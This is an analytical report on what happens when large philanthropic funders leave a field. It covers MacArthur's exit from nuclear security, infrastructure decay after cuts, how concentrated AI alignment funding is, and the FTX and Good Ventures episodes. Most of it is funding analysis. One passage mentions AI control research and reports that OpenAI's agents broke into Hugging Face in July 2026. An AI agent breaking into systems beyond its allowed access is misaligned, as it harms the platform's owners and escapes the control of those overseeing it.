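| Keep the field's anchor organisations going | 10 | $12.8 million | Good progress |
| Bring in new people and organisations | 13 | $5.5 million | Mixed progress |
| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | 5 | $4.3 million | Some progress |
| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | 5 | $3.1 million | Some progress |

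The anchor organisations, which included the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Stimson Center and a Harvard research group, received true exit grants that they could spend as they liked while they looked for other donors. But half of the money in the table went to new projects and people that would soon need another funder. Many of the 88 earlier grantees got much less. The foundation initially set aside $2.6 million in final grants for organisations outside the new scheme.

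At about $10 million a year, the closing programme was also smaller than what it replaced, so the cut began before the exit did.

The evaluators interviewed 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024, and roughly half of the interviews were with grantees. All ten anchor organisations had tried to raise money, and nearly half had found at least some funding to replace MacArthur's. Most still doubted that they could carry on as before. A couple thought their organisation or the field was in crisis, and a couple were confident about the future.

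This is a moderately good result for organisations that had three years' notice, an average of almost $1.3 million each and a funder that introduced them to other donors. It is also an early result, because the interviews stopped while the last projects were finishing and so cannot show which organisations closed or shrank in 2025. MacArthur paid for the evaluation, although the evaluators did criticise its timing.

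In July 2021, Tierney wrote to supporters "with considerable urgency" about the loss (*'A big blow'*, Tierney 2021). He later told Inside Philanthropy that his organisation was very stable and would adjust. He would naturally stress the danger in a letter to potential donors, and may have played it down in an interview, but his organisation did at least survive the first years.

#### What other donors did

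Longview entered the field because MacArthur was leaving. It reasoned that many good people would soon need money and that a new donor could help redirect the field. Its first grant was $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, mainly for policies to stop a conflict from escalating into nuclear war. It also hired Carl Robichaud, who had run nuclear grants at the Carnegie Corporation of New York, another large foundation.

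Toma expected the shortfall to be only about $5 million a year after 2023, because $10 million in new grants from Longview would partly replace MacArthur's $15 million. But Longview had no fixed budget and had said only that it could spend about $10 million if its staff found enough good opportunities. It also had its own priorities, so even if it spent that much, a former MacArthur grantee could lose all its funding while the field's total fell only slightly.

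In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation announced a pooled fund with Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025), the partners committed up to $10.2 million, of which Carnegie was to provide up to $4 million over two years. The total is less than MacArthur gave in an average year, and some of it came from donors already active in the field. The fund also pays for specific projects that applicants propose. The Carnegie Corporation lists an award of $190,000 to the Carnegie Endowment, one of MacArthur's anchor organisations, for work on relations between China and the West. Such a grant helps, but it can't cover rent and permanent staff as MacArthur's flexible grants did.

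The replacement money therefore arrived late and came with different conditions. It is harder to say whether the field has shrunk as much as people feared. In a report that urged new donors to step in, Toma had predicted a massive and possibly irreversible loss of skilled people with "very high confidence". In *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises* (2026), Gross described fewer jobs for young specialists and a shrinking pool of expertise, but he also blamed fading public interest and the end of the last arms treaty between America and Russia. He put private funding at $40–50 million a year, about what Toma reported before the exit, and expected it to fall further.

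MacArthur's share was so large partly because other funders had already left the field. An opinion article in The Hill listed seven other foundations that had apparently given up on it, including Ford, Rockefeller and Hewlett. The list is unreliable in at least one case, since the Skoll Foundation later said that it had no plans to change its nuclear work. But the general pattern is plausible. Every exit makes a field more dependent on the remaining funders, even if they don't change their own giving.

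Toma did see some benefit in the disruption. Funders sometimes keep a weak organisation alive for years out of habit or loyalty, giving it enough money to survive but too little to do much. A large funder's exit forces a decision about whether to merge or close. If some of MacArthur's former grantees do close, some of those closures may be overdue.

### Exits with more notice, and with none

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, America's largest private funder of biomedical research, ended a $60 million programme without warning in February 2025. The programme helped universities and colleges make their science teaching more inclusive. Recipients at 104 institutions were only in the third year of six-year awards when they learned by email that payments would stop. *Trump 2.0* (2025), a blog post that quotes *Science*'s report, adds that the email gave no reason and that the programme disappeared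 from the institute's website.

If the institute had divided the money evenly between institutions and years, each institution would have lost nearly $300,000 it had expected. At Wellesley College, the programme had paid for faculty training, science internships and workshops, according to The Wellesley News. A shortage of money is unlikely to explain the decision, because the institute had an endowment of nearly $26 billion. The obvious suspicion is that the decision was political, because President Trump had ordered an end to federal diversity programmes a couple of weeks earlier, but the institute did not confirm this.

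The funder in this case stopped a programme in a day, even though its founder had died in 1976 and endowed funders without a living donor tend to change direction slowly. Grantees were not protected by the remaining term of their grants, which they usually count on as their minimum notice.

The Hewlett Foundation's exit from nuclear security was much gentler. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) describes an exploratory programme that began in 2008. Hewlett intended it to be temporary but set no closing date at first, extended it in 2011 and made the last grants in 2014. Recipients knew from the start that the money would end, but for the first few years they couldn't know when.

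Bill Gates's plan to spend down his foundation over two decades is the opposite extreme. The Gates Foundation gave more than $6.5 billion to American research institutions over the ten years that Shekhtman and colleagues studied, so its absence will matter. Twenty years is long enough to train successors at a university and find a permanent host for a database. But any particular programme could still end sooner, since the foundation can change its priorities many times before the money runs out.

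| Funder and programme | Reason for the end | Notice | Closing support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes, inclusive teaching | None given | None | None; payments stopped mid-award |
| MacArthur, nuclear security | No clear path to its goal | About three years | About $30 million |
| Hewlett, nuclear security | Temporary by design | End expected, date initially open | Last grants in 2014 |
| Gates, whole fortune | Founder's spend-down | About two decades | Rising spending before the end |

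All four funders could afford a generous exit, but the notice and closing support they gave varied widely, depending on how each decision came about. A funder that ends a programme for political or legal reasons may feel unable to phase it out over three years.

### How infrastructure fails after a cut

Skilled staff usually leave first, because they can find other work and have a reason to start looking as soon as they hear that the money may end. In the nuclear field, a few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to go, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. This happened while MacArthur was still paying its closing grants. Long notice therefore gives managers time to raise money, but it also gives employees time to leave.

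Losing a few people can be serious when a small group does most of the work, as at Astropy. Anyone can read the code after they leave, but a newcomer has to learn why it works as it does and which changes would break other people's programs.

Maintenance lapses next, but the damage is easy to miss at first because a software library or database keeps working after its grant ends. The remaining staff answer urgent requests and postpone the rest. Then a new version of Python or a change in a file format breaks something, and nobody has time to fix it. Even without a technical fault, a database goes out of date once nobody is adding newly published results.

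Users then look for substitutes. A laboratory that needs an analysis this month can't wait for a funding decision next year, so it switches to a rival tool or writes its own. Once it has rewritten its procedures and retrained its students, it has little reason to return. The original tool is left with fewer users to report faults, contribute fixes or write letters of support to a possible new funder. If a good substitute exists, science may lose little. The worst outcome is that several laboratories each build a private, inferior version of the same tool.

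Money that arrives after this point buys less. Suppose a project loses funding for two maintainers, each paid $150,000 a year, for 18 months. The cut saves $450,000. When the funding returns, the project hires two replacements, who each need nine months to learn the system, at a total cost of $225,000. If they must also do the three person-years of postponed work, that costs another $450,000. Restoring the project then costs $675,000, or 50% more than the cut saved, and the users who left may not come back.

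These numbers are only an illustration. Some postponed work turns out to be unnecessary, and a former maintainer may return and need no training. The decline can also stop at any stage if an employer takes over a salary or volunteers step in. Several software projects continued through the 31 months without a funding call from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and then won grants from its successor fund.

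### How long databases survive

Biological databases provide some evidence of how often this kind of infrastructure shuts down. In 2015, Attwood and colleagues reported on the fate of 326 public databases over 18 years. More than 60% had shut down, and another 14% were archives that nobody updated any more. Those archives correspond to the stage where users can still read old entries but have begun to look elsewhere. Only about a quarter of the databases were still in full operation. At a steady rate, that would mean losing between 7% and 8% of the fully operating databases each year.

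Most of the surviving databases were important to their host institution's main work and had its core support. That support may have saved them, but institutions also choose to support the databases that people use most, and those might have survived anyway. The study doesn't separate the two explanations.

The 60% is best read as the death rate of databases from all causes, of which foundation exits are probably a small part. A database can also close because its founder retires, a public grant ends or a better database absorbs its contents. The Scientist's *Save Our Data* notes that individual researchers started most biological databases and that the databases' survival depends on those researchers' continuing enthusiasm. Public funders change course too. *Model organism databases* (Oliver, Lock and colleagues, 2016) warned that policy changes at major funding agencies were threatening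 professionally maintained databases.

Imker's *Funding and Operating Organizations for Long-Lived Molecular Biology Databases* identifies who funded 67 databases that had lasted. Most acknowledged more than one funder, and governments were the most common source. This doesn't show that having several funders kept the databases running, because the sample excludes databases that closed, which may also have had several.

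### How often do exits do harm?

None of these studies measures how often a large foundation closes a programme that a field depends on. The closest evidence comes from the tax returns, where slightly more than 10% of funding ties that had lasted seven years were missing the next year. That figure overstates how often funders leave permanently, because it includes pauses. It also understates how often individual projects lose funding, because a university can lose one grant and keep its tie to the funder through another.

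The rate at MacArthur was far higher. Within about five years of listing 18 programmes on its website, it was winding down 13 areas, and it later closed or scheduled the end of all four Big Bets. Criminal justice reform lost its largest funder, as did nuclear security. MacArthur had supplied 25% of American foundation money for criminal justice reform between 2014 and 2018. But Inside Philanthropy singled MacArthur out because the scale and timing of its changes were unique, so it is a poor guide to other foundations.

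Even less is known about how many exits do lasting damage, and the published cases will make it seem more common than it is. Suppose that 100 foundations leave a field and ten of the exits do serious harm. If journalists and researchers write about eight of those ten but only nine of the other 90, then eight of the 17 published cases, or 47%, will be harmful, although the true figure is 10%. MacArthur's exit is well known because the foundation was large, the field was small and the grantees were skilled at getting attention. When a foundation stops funding a database and a university takes over the cost, people seldom write about it.

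There is also a bias towards understating harm. Evaluators interview organisations that still exist, so they don't hear from those that have closed. Former grantees who hope for another grant may play down their criticism of an exit. I think the publicity bias distorts the count of harmful exits more, but leaving out closed organisations could hide the worst cases.

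## How concentrated is funding for AI alignment research?

The harm from a funder's exit depends partly on its share of the field's funding. MacArthur supplied about a third of the philanthropic money for nuclear security. Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025, according to the fullest public count, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, last updated 1 November). That count combines alignment research with training, policy work and some research on AI welfare.

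### Who gives the money

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Its own upper limit |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | Its own target |
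| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for one round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Grants to 1 November, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | $10M | Pledge of €50M over three to seven years |
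| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Grants to 1 November, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Manifund's estimate |
| **Total** | **$566M** | **$1,852M** | |

Several of these organisations pass on other people's money. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, and Astralis pools contributions from more than a dozen. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises donations from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Lightcone Commons lets several donors share one panel of evaluators.

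The 2025 entry for Coefficient Giving combines two public lists of grants, $324 million from its AI fund and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Some of the $85 million may have gone to risks other than AI. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a lower total of $351 million committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. That description doesn't mention policy grants, which may account for part of the difference.

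The large figures for 2026 are much weaker evidence of alignment funding. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. By November it hadn't published a list of recipients. Longview directed more than $75 million to all causes in 2025 and publicly says only that its 2026 total will be "substantially bigger". Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give across all its focus areas, which include animal welfare. Astralis had raised or directed more than $60 million by August and hoped to reach $100 million by the end of the year.

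The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figure is the most reliable of the large ones because the fund has published each grant it recommended. Its recommendations for the main round total $63.13 million, but the fund has already revised that total down once and has yet to announce three smaller rounds.

Funding forecasts in this field can easily be wrong by a factor of two. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated Longview's 2026 giving from a running total on its website, which had risen from $89 million to $266 million in six months. Doubling that rise gives $354 million, but by November the estimate was $200 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund underestimated its main round, which it had expected to distribute $14–28 million.

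### What the total leaves out

The table covers only philanthropic grants. It excludes government institutes' own budgets and AI companies' spending on their internal safety teams. The company spending is probably the largest omission, and companies rarely publish it.

Some outside programmes give a sense of scale. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of more than £27 million, with money from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and two funders in the table. NVIDIA has promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years. That would average $50 million a year, about 9% of the 2025 philanthropic total, but computing time can't be used to pay salaries. In the United States, two federal agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, jointly offer universities awards of about $1.5 million each for work on interpretability, control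 and related subjects.

Leaving out companies' internal budgets and government money makes sense for measuring dependence. A training programme that loses its main grant can't apply to Anthropic's internal research budget, and most of the government money goes to universities or to the institutes' own staff. But this means the 72% is Coefficient Giving's share of the money that independent organisations can hope to receive, not its share of all alignment research funding.

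### How many funders does the field really have?

With $409 million out of $566.2 million, Coefficient Giving's funder share in 2025 was 72.2%. The other shares were 10.6% for Longview, 6.2% for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, 5.3% for Macroscopic, 2.6% for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, 1.8% for Schmidt Sciences, 1.1% for Manifund and 0.2% for the Transformative AI Fund's predecessor. The effective number of funders is therefore

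1 / (0.722² + 0.106² + 0.062² + 0.053² + 0.026² + 0.018² + 0.011² + 0.002²) ≈ 1 / 0.54 ≈ 1.85

Manifund's database of past grants, Trace, lists more than 800 funders. In 2025 the money was more concentrated than if two funders had each provided half of it.

The effective number of funders measures how evenly funding is divided, not the total amount. If Coefficient Giving stopped giving and every other funder gave the same amount as before, the effective number would rise to about 4.1, even though the field would have lost 72% of its income.

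The result for 2025 is fairly stable under most of the corrections one could make:

| Change to the 2025 figures | Coefficient Giving's share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 1.85 |
| Remove $1.75M that one fund gave through Manifund | 72% | 1.84 |
| Use Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351M | 69% | 2.0 |
| Add $30M for Astralis and $7M for the Future of Life Institute | 68% | 2.1 |
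| Add $100M of undisclosed Coefficient Giving grants | 76% | 1.7 |
| Raise the field's total to $750M, with the rest from many small donors | 55% | 3.2 |

Double counting has little effect, because the funders that pass money to each other are small. The $1.75 million is what the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave through its Manifund account. The addition for Astralis makes funding look more diverse than it is, because it counts all the money from the foundation's first 18 months in one year.

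Undisclosed grants could matter more. The $100 million in the table is only an illustration, but Coefficient Giving certainly makes grants that don't appear on its public lists. In 2026, Manifund found at least three missing grants, worth more than $240 million in total: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Other donors may also make undisclosed grants, which would lower Coefficient Giving's share.

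The last row is based on a comparison in Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which put climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security in 2024. Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million that year, so other donors, or its own policy grants, would have had to supply several hundred million dollars more. The "20 times" is probably imprecise, because all the other funders in Manifund's table gave only $157 million in 2025. Even if the 2025 total was $750 million, the top of the range, more than half of it came from Coefficient Giving.

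Another low estimate is unreliable because it undercounts Coefficient Giving's funding. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter article, puts the foundation's share at 30–40% of all tracked funding, based on $336 million since 2017. The foundation's own figures for 2024 and 2025 alone add up to $519 million.

#### One adviser or one fortune?

The calculation treats all the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends as one funder's money. This is right for the risk of a change in strategy, since the same staff choose the grants. But it overstates how much funding would be at risk if Good Ventures lost money, because other donors provide some of the funds. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

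If the AI grants had the same mix, Good Ventures supplied about $327 million of the $409 million, or 58% of the field's money. If the remaining $82 million were split evenly among 20 donors, the effective number of funders would be about 2.8. The foundation doesn't publish the actual mix for AI, which could be quite different.

Few people make the funding decisions, too. Manifund counts 43 staff on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused grantmaking teams. If they commit $1 billion this year, they will average about $23 million each. In September, the foundation said that a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It also said that it had approved the Tsimerman grant 12 days after the first conversation. Grantees get answers sooner with fewer approvals, but their support depends even more on the one officer who knows their work.

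Other donors do not always form their opinions independently. Coefficient Giving said in 2025 that it advised more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety, and that it could connect them with Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The head of the Tactical Opportunities Fund also sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says that most of the capital dozens of philanthropists hope to spend is waiting on "a tiny number of grant and investment advisors". A new donor who relies on one of these advisors adds money to the field but may not add an independent judgment about what to fund.

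### Can Coefficient Giving's 2026 figure be right?

In the bulletin's 2026 figures, Coefficient Giving's share falls to 54% and the effective number of funders rises to 3.0. Both results depend heavily on the $1 billion figure at the top of the table, which looks too high at first.

Smith (2026) wrote in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the foundation was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. It had already promised half of that to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). The other $1 billion has to cover everything else, including farm animal welfare and biosecurity. Biosecurity had received more than $150 million by September, which leaves at most $850 million for AI safety. In an advertisement published in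 the spring, Coefficient Giving expected about $1 billion for AI and biosecurity together, which is consistent with that limit.

But the foundation's expectations rose during the year. In its September post, it said AI work was on track for more than $1 billion, not counting biosecurity, and reported $352 million in AI commitments in August alone. The $2 billion total, which is Smith's wording, may be out of date or too low. Berger told Smith that the foundation had already spent more than twice as much this year as last year, when the total was over $1 billion. That seems to put 2026 above $2 billion with four months to go.

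The subtraction also combines promised money with money already granted. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reports that by 30 November the foundation had funded 30 GiveWell recommendations this year, worth $373.4 million. Well under half of the $1 billion for GiveWell had therefore become grants by then, so if the total counts only grants, more of it could have gone to AI.

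The $1 billion for AI safety is therefore credible as a total of commitments, but it overstates how much grantees will be able to spend in 2026, because some of the largest commitments cover several years. Redwood's funding is for two years, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on trends in AI, will receive $68 million over three years.

If Coefficient Giving is counted at $850 million and everyone else as in the table, its share would be 50% and the effective number 3.4. Its traceable grants for 2026 total $527 million, with $287 million on the two public lists and another $240 million that Manifund found missing from them. If only those grants were counted, its share would be 38% and the effective number 4.7. That comparison is unfair, however, because it counts only traceable grants for Coefficient Giving but includes money the other funders hope to give.

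If Coefficient Giving reaches $1 billion but the next four funders in the table reach only half of their expected totals, its share is 65% and the effective number of funders is 2.2, similar to 2025. Most of the apparent progress towards a broader funding base therefore depends on those four, and the largest of them had published no AI safety grants by November.

Funding has also diversified less than it appears to have, because some funders share donors or projects. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, joined Tallinn as a donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round and supplied $29.03 million of the $63.13 million. He also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Moving those sums to the top row raises that row's share from 54% to 56% and lowers the effective number to 2.9. Other overlaps are smaller. For example, Astralis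 Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth about $10 million, is a collaboration with Macroscopic, and both funders could include it in their totals.

### What the average hides

Suppose a field has ten organisations of equal size and one foundation pays 72% of their combined costs. It might pay 72% of every budget, or it might pay the whole budget of seven organisations, a fifth of the eighth's and nothing to the last two. The field-wide share is the same in both cases, but if the foundation leaves, all ten have to shrink drastically in the first case, while seven close and two carry on as before in the second.

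Organisations probably depend on Good Ventures to different degrees. Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source like Good Ventures. If organisations receiving a third of the field's money kept the foundation's share of their funding to 50%, it would have to provide an average of 83% of the other organisations' funding for its overall share to be 72%. The organisations best able to attract other donors would then be safer than less prominent ones, which would depend on the foundation more than the average suggests.

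Organisations vary widely in how much they rely on a single funder, though few publish enough to calculate an exact share. BlueDot Impact began as a training programme and now also makes grants. Its chief executive said in September that it had raised $71 million in total. Coefficient Giving's three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025 is 36% of that. Its true share must be higher, because it made another grant, of unstated size, when it handed BlueDot a programme for people changing careers.

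The Center for AI Safety, which organised a widely signed statement on the risk of extinction from AI, received nearly half of its operating revenue from Coefficient Giving in 2022 and 2023, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

Redwood Research is probably far more dependent. It develops methods for controlling AI systems that may be working against their users, and it helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, using tax filings, reports that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9 million. An organisation can record a large grant in one year and spend it over several, so the drop doesn't show that a donor withdrew. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood $36,566,000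 in November 2025.

Coefficient Giving's newer commitment to Redwood, more than $70 million over two years, is at least $35 million a year, or twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024. Even if other donors now gave as much as Redwood spent that year, Coefficient Giving would still provide about 92% of the money. Other donors would have to give more than $35 million a year to bring that share below half.

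Growth of this kind also shortens the time an organization can operate on its reserves. Redwood's assets had fallen to $6.5 million by the end of 2024, enough for more than two years without income at that year's spending. At $35 million a year, the same reserves would last about ten weeks. The new grants have presumably added to the reserves, but Redwood would need almost $80 million to cover as long a period as before.

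Epoch AI is a milder case. Its new grant from Coefficient Giving is worth about $23 million a year and, in total, more than double what the foundation gave it over the previous four years combined. The earlier support therefore averaged less than $8.5 million a year, so the foundation's yearly support is rising at least 2.7-fold while Epoch roughly triples its capacity. These figures suggest that Coefficient Giving is paying for a large part of the expansion, but they don't show who is paying for the rest.

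A list of donors can also mislead. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research organisation's main supporters for 2025. The average grant that year was about $370,000 at Schmidt Sciences and $390,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Together, one average grant from each would have covered less than 3% of the $30 million. FAR.AI may have received much more than the average from both, but the list of names doesn't show whether it has several real alternatives or one main funder and some smaller ones.

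METR, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, sought a broader range of funders. Its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2022, and METR's donors now include the Pew Charitable Trusts and several foundations from outside the usual AI safety network. The British government pays for Inspect, so its effective number of funders is close to one, but this dependence would not appear in a count of foundation grants.

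Funding is most concentrated for new projects. The founder of Coordinal Research, an independent AI safety project, described the field in a postmortem as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient Giving had turned down the project's request for $1 million, so the founder had reason to be disappointed, but Manifund's table supports part of the complaint. Only six of the 13 funders accept general applications, and together they expect to give $142 million in 2026, less than 8% of the total. Coefficient Giving partly makes up for this with open calls, including one for people who want to start new AI safety organisations. One of its calls covers training programmes, shared offices and online infrastructure, so the same team decides whether to fund many of the things alignment researchers share.

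## What happened when alignment funders failed or changed their minds?

Coefficient Giving dominates alignment funding partly because its largest rival collapsed. In early 2022, alignment researchers could apply to two very rich donors, Good Ventures and the people behind FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. By the end of that year, FTX was bankrupt and Good Ventures had much less to give. In June 2024, when its assets had partly recovered, Good Ventures decided to stop funding some of the work it had supported.

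### Two fortunes shrink in one year

Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. Both companies' shares fell steeply in 2022, and the assets available to Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving's name at the time) fell by about half. The assets later recovered to about three-quarters of their peak.

A donor who plans to spend a whole fortune has to give less when it shrinks. Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give $500 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2022, but cut that to $350 million. This was still $50 million more than the year before, so the charities lost only part of an expected increase. Open Philanthropy also raised its funding bar, the amount of good it must expect from each dollar to make a grant, so a project could fall below the bar without getting any worse.

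FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave money through the FTX Foundation, which opened its Future Fund in February 2022. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, in its first year to reduce risks from AI and pandemics and improve humanity's long-term prospects. On 10 November the fund's whole team resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

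Published totals for FTX's giving differ by hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly because they cover different things. The June and September figures below come from the Future Fund, and the other two come from The New York Times.

| Total | Date in 2022 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $132 million | End of June | 262 Future Fund grants and investments |
| $160 million | Start of September | Future Fund commitments |
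| $90 million | October | Money already given through the Future Fund |
| $530 million | After the collapse | Grants and investments in AI by Bankman-Fried and colleagues |

If the September and October figures are both right, the fund had promised about $70 million that it had not yet paid. Some of that was probably in instalments not yet due.

The $530 million includes FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic, which leaves only about $30 million for everyone else in AI. The investment shouldn't count as lost alignment funding, because Anthropic kept the cash FTX had paid even after the administrators of FTX's bankruptcy sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. A nonprofit that had received a grant had no shares for the administrators to sell, so the administrators could only ask for the money back.

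### Grants that had to be returned

American bankruptcy law allows administrators to recover payments that an insolvent company made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, if the company did not get fair value in return. Grants are exposed to these clawbacks because the donor gets nothing of commercial value for them. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all its grants fell within the two years. A cautious recipient had to stop spending FTX money already in its account, so its usable reserves shrank before anyone sued.

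Effective Ventures, a charity that housed many organisations in the effective altruism movement (whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers), agreed to repay about $26.8 million, which was everything its British and American arms had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, said it would return $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. FTX's administrators also sought records of $6.5 million that FTX paid the Center for AI Safety.

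Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, had to defend itself against a lawsuit. Its chief executive, Oliver Habryka, described the outcome in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, the nonprofit's late 2024 appeal for donations. Lightcone returned about half of what it had received from the Future Fund and spent another 15% on lawyers, which left it with about 35%. Habryka also spent most of his energy on the case for a year.

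The case then reduced what Lightcone could expect from another donor. Jaan Tallinn and an affiliated organisation provided $1.7 million towards the settlement, partly as an advance on future gifts. Tallinn would withhold half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for Lightcone until the withheld amount reached $1.29 million. Lightcone's funding from FTX and from Tallinn was therefore not independent.

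Individual researchers had almost no reserves. Some had presumably left jobs or turned down other offers because they expected a grant that now wouldn't arrive. Open Philanthropy invited people who had lost FTX funding to apply for emergency support, but it also paused most of its other new commitments to long-term causes while it worked out how far to raise its bar for grants. It had lost a large part of its own assets and suddenly had many more applicants.

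Both funders were in trouble at once partly through bad luck, since the fraud at FTX had nothing to do with Facebook. But they were also correlated funders, donors whose giving tends to rise and fall together because their wealth or views have a common source. Cryptocurrencies and technology shares had both boomed in 2021 and slumped in 2022, which alignment researchers could have seen without knowing about the fraud.

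### Good Ventures narrows its giving

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" and, by default, would not enter new ones in the near term. The sub-causes it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It generally planned to keep increasing its grants through Open Philanthropy, so its priorities changed but its total spending was not being cut. It said that the donors, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

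Good Ventures explained that it had expanded too fast. It had been adding programmes to give at the rate a spend-down requires, and had underestimated how much of its leaders' time each new one would take. It now wanted fewer strategies, ones its leaders believed in more strongly.

Alexander Berger, who runs Open Philanthropy, responded on the Effective Altruism Forum. He apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise and for Open Philanthropy's failure to anticipate it better. He also called the field's reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophes. He said Open Philanthropy would bring forward its plans to advise other donors. Until it found other donors, its staff would have to meet a higher bar for any grant that might take up much of Good Ventures' attention.

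Neither announcement listed the sub-causes. Forum members pieced together a partial list from what they had heard: wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and "digital minds", which is research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Grants to build up the rationality community, the people who discuss how to reason better on and around LessWrong, also ended. Several members asked for a full list so that donors would know which gaps to fill. Good Ventures hoped that other donors would take over some of the work, but not publishing a list made this harder.

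#### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz answered critics at length and objected when they reduced his reasons to fear of bad publicity. He wrote that energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were all more limited than money. One example was his anxiety about retribution for his political spending, which he was willing to bear because he believed in the work. Another was insect welfare, which he had thought about for a long time without becoming convinced that it should come before chickens, cows or pigs. It didn't cost much, but small areas like it kept accumulating.

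He also felt responsible for what grantees did with the money. He didn't want to keep finding out that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He thought that putting an intermediary between himself and the grantees wouldn't help. He had once proposed endowing an independent grantmaker, and his team had told him that critics would still blame Good Ventures for the grantmaker's choices.

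He had experienced some of this in San Francisco, where people blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. He hadn't voted for Boudin, but in 2019 he had funded unrelated work by a group that later supported Boudin. A public clarification helped only a little.

For anyone who depends on an adviser like Open Philanthropy, the most important of his reasons was that he had stopped trusting it to choose for him in these areas. He had first tried to remove individual grants that he regretted, but he found that his impression of a grant when it was proposed was a poor guide to whether he would regret it later. He couldn't get to know every grantee, and he wrote that he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. So he excluded whole categories and accepted that this would exclude some good projects.

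The collapse of FTX had made this worse. While FTX was giving, Moskovitz had felt that the field was gaining large donors who could share the burden with him. By 2024, he wrote, it no longer felt true that "tomorrow, there will be more of us."

#### Did Good Ventures blacklist a community?

Habryka accused Good Ventures of presenting something closer to a blacklist as a reduction in priorities. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which remained one of Good Ventures' main priorities, yet Open Philanthropy could no longer recommend a grant to it. In his account, the new rules excluded people for their methods, associations or the conclusions they had reached while pursuing the same goal as Moskovitz. He thought this would discourage researchers from following an argument wherever it led.

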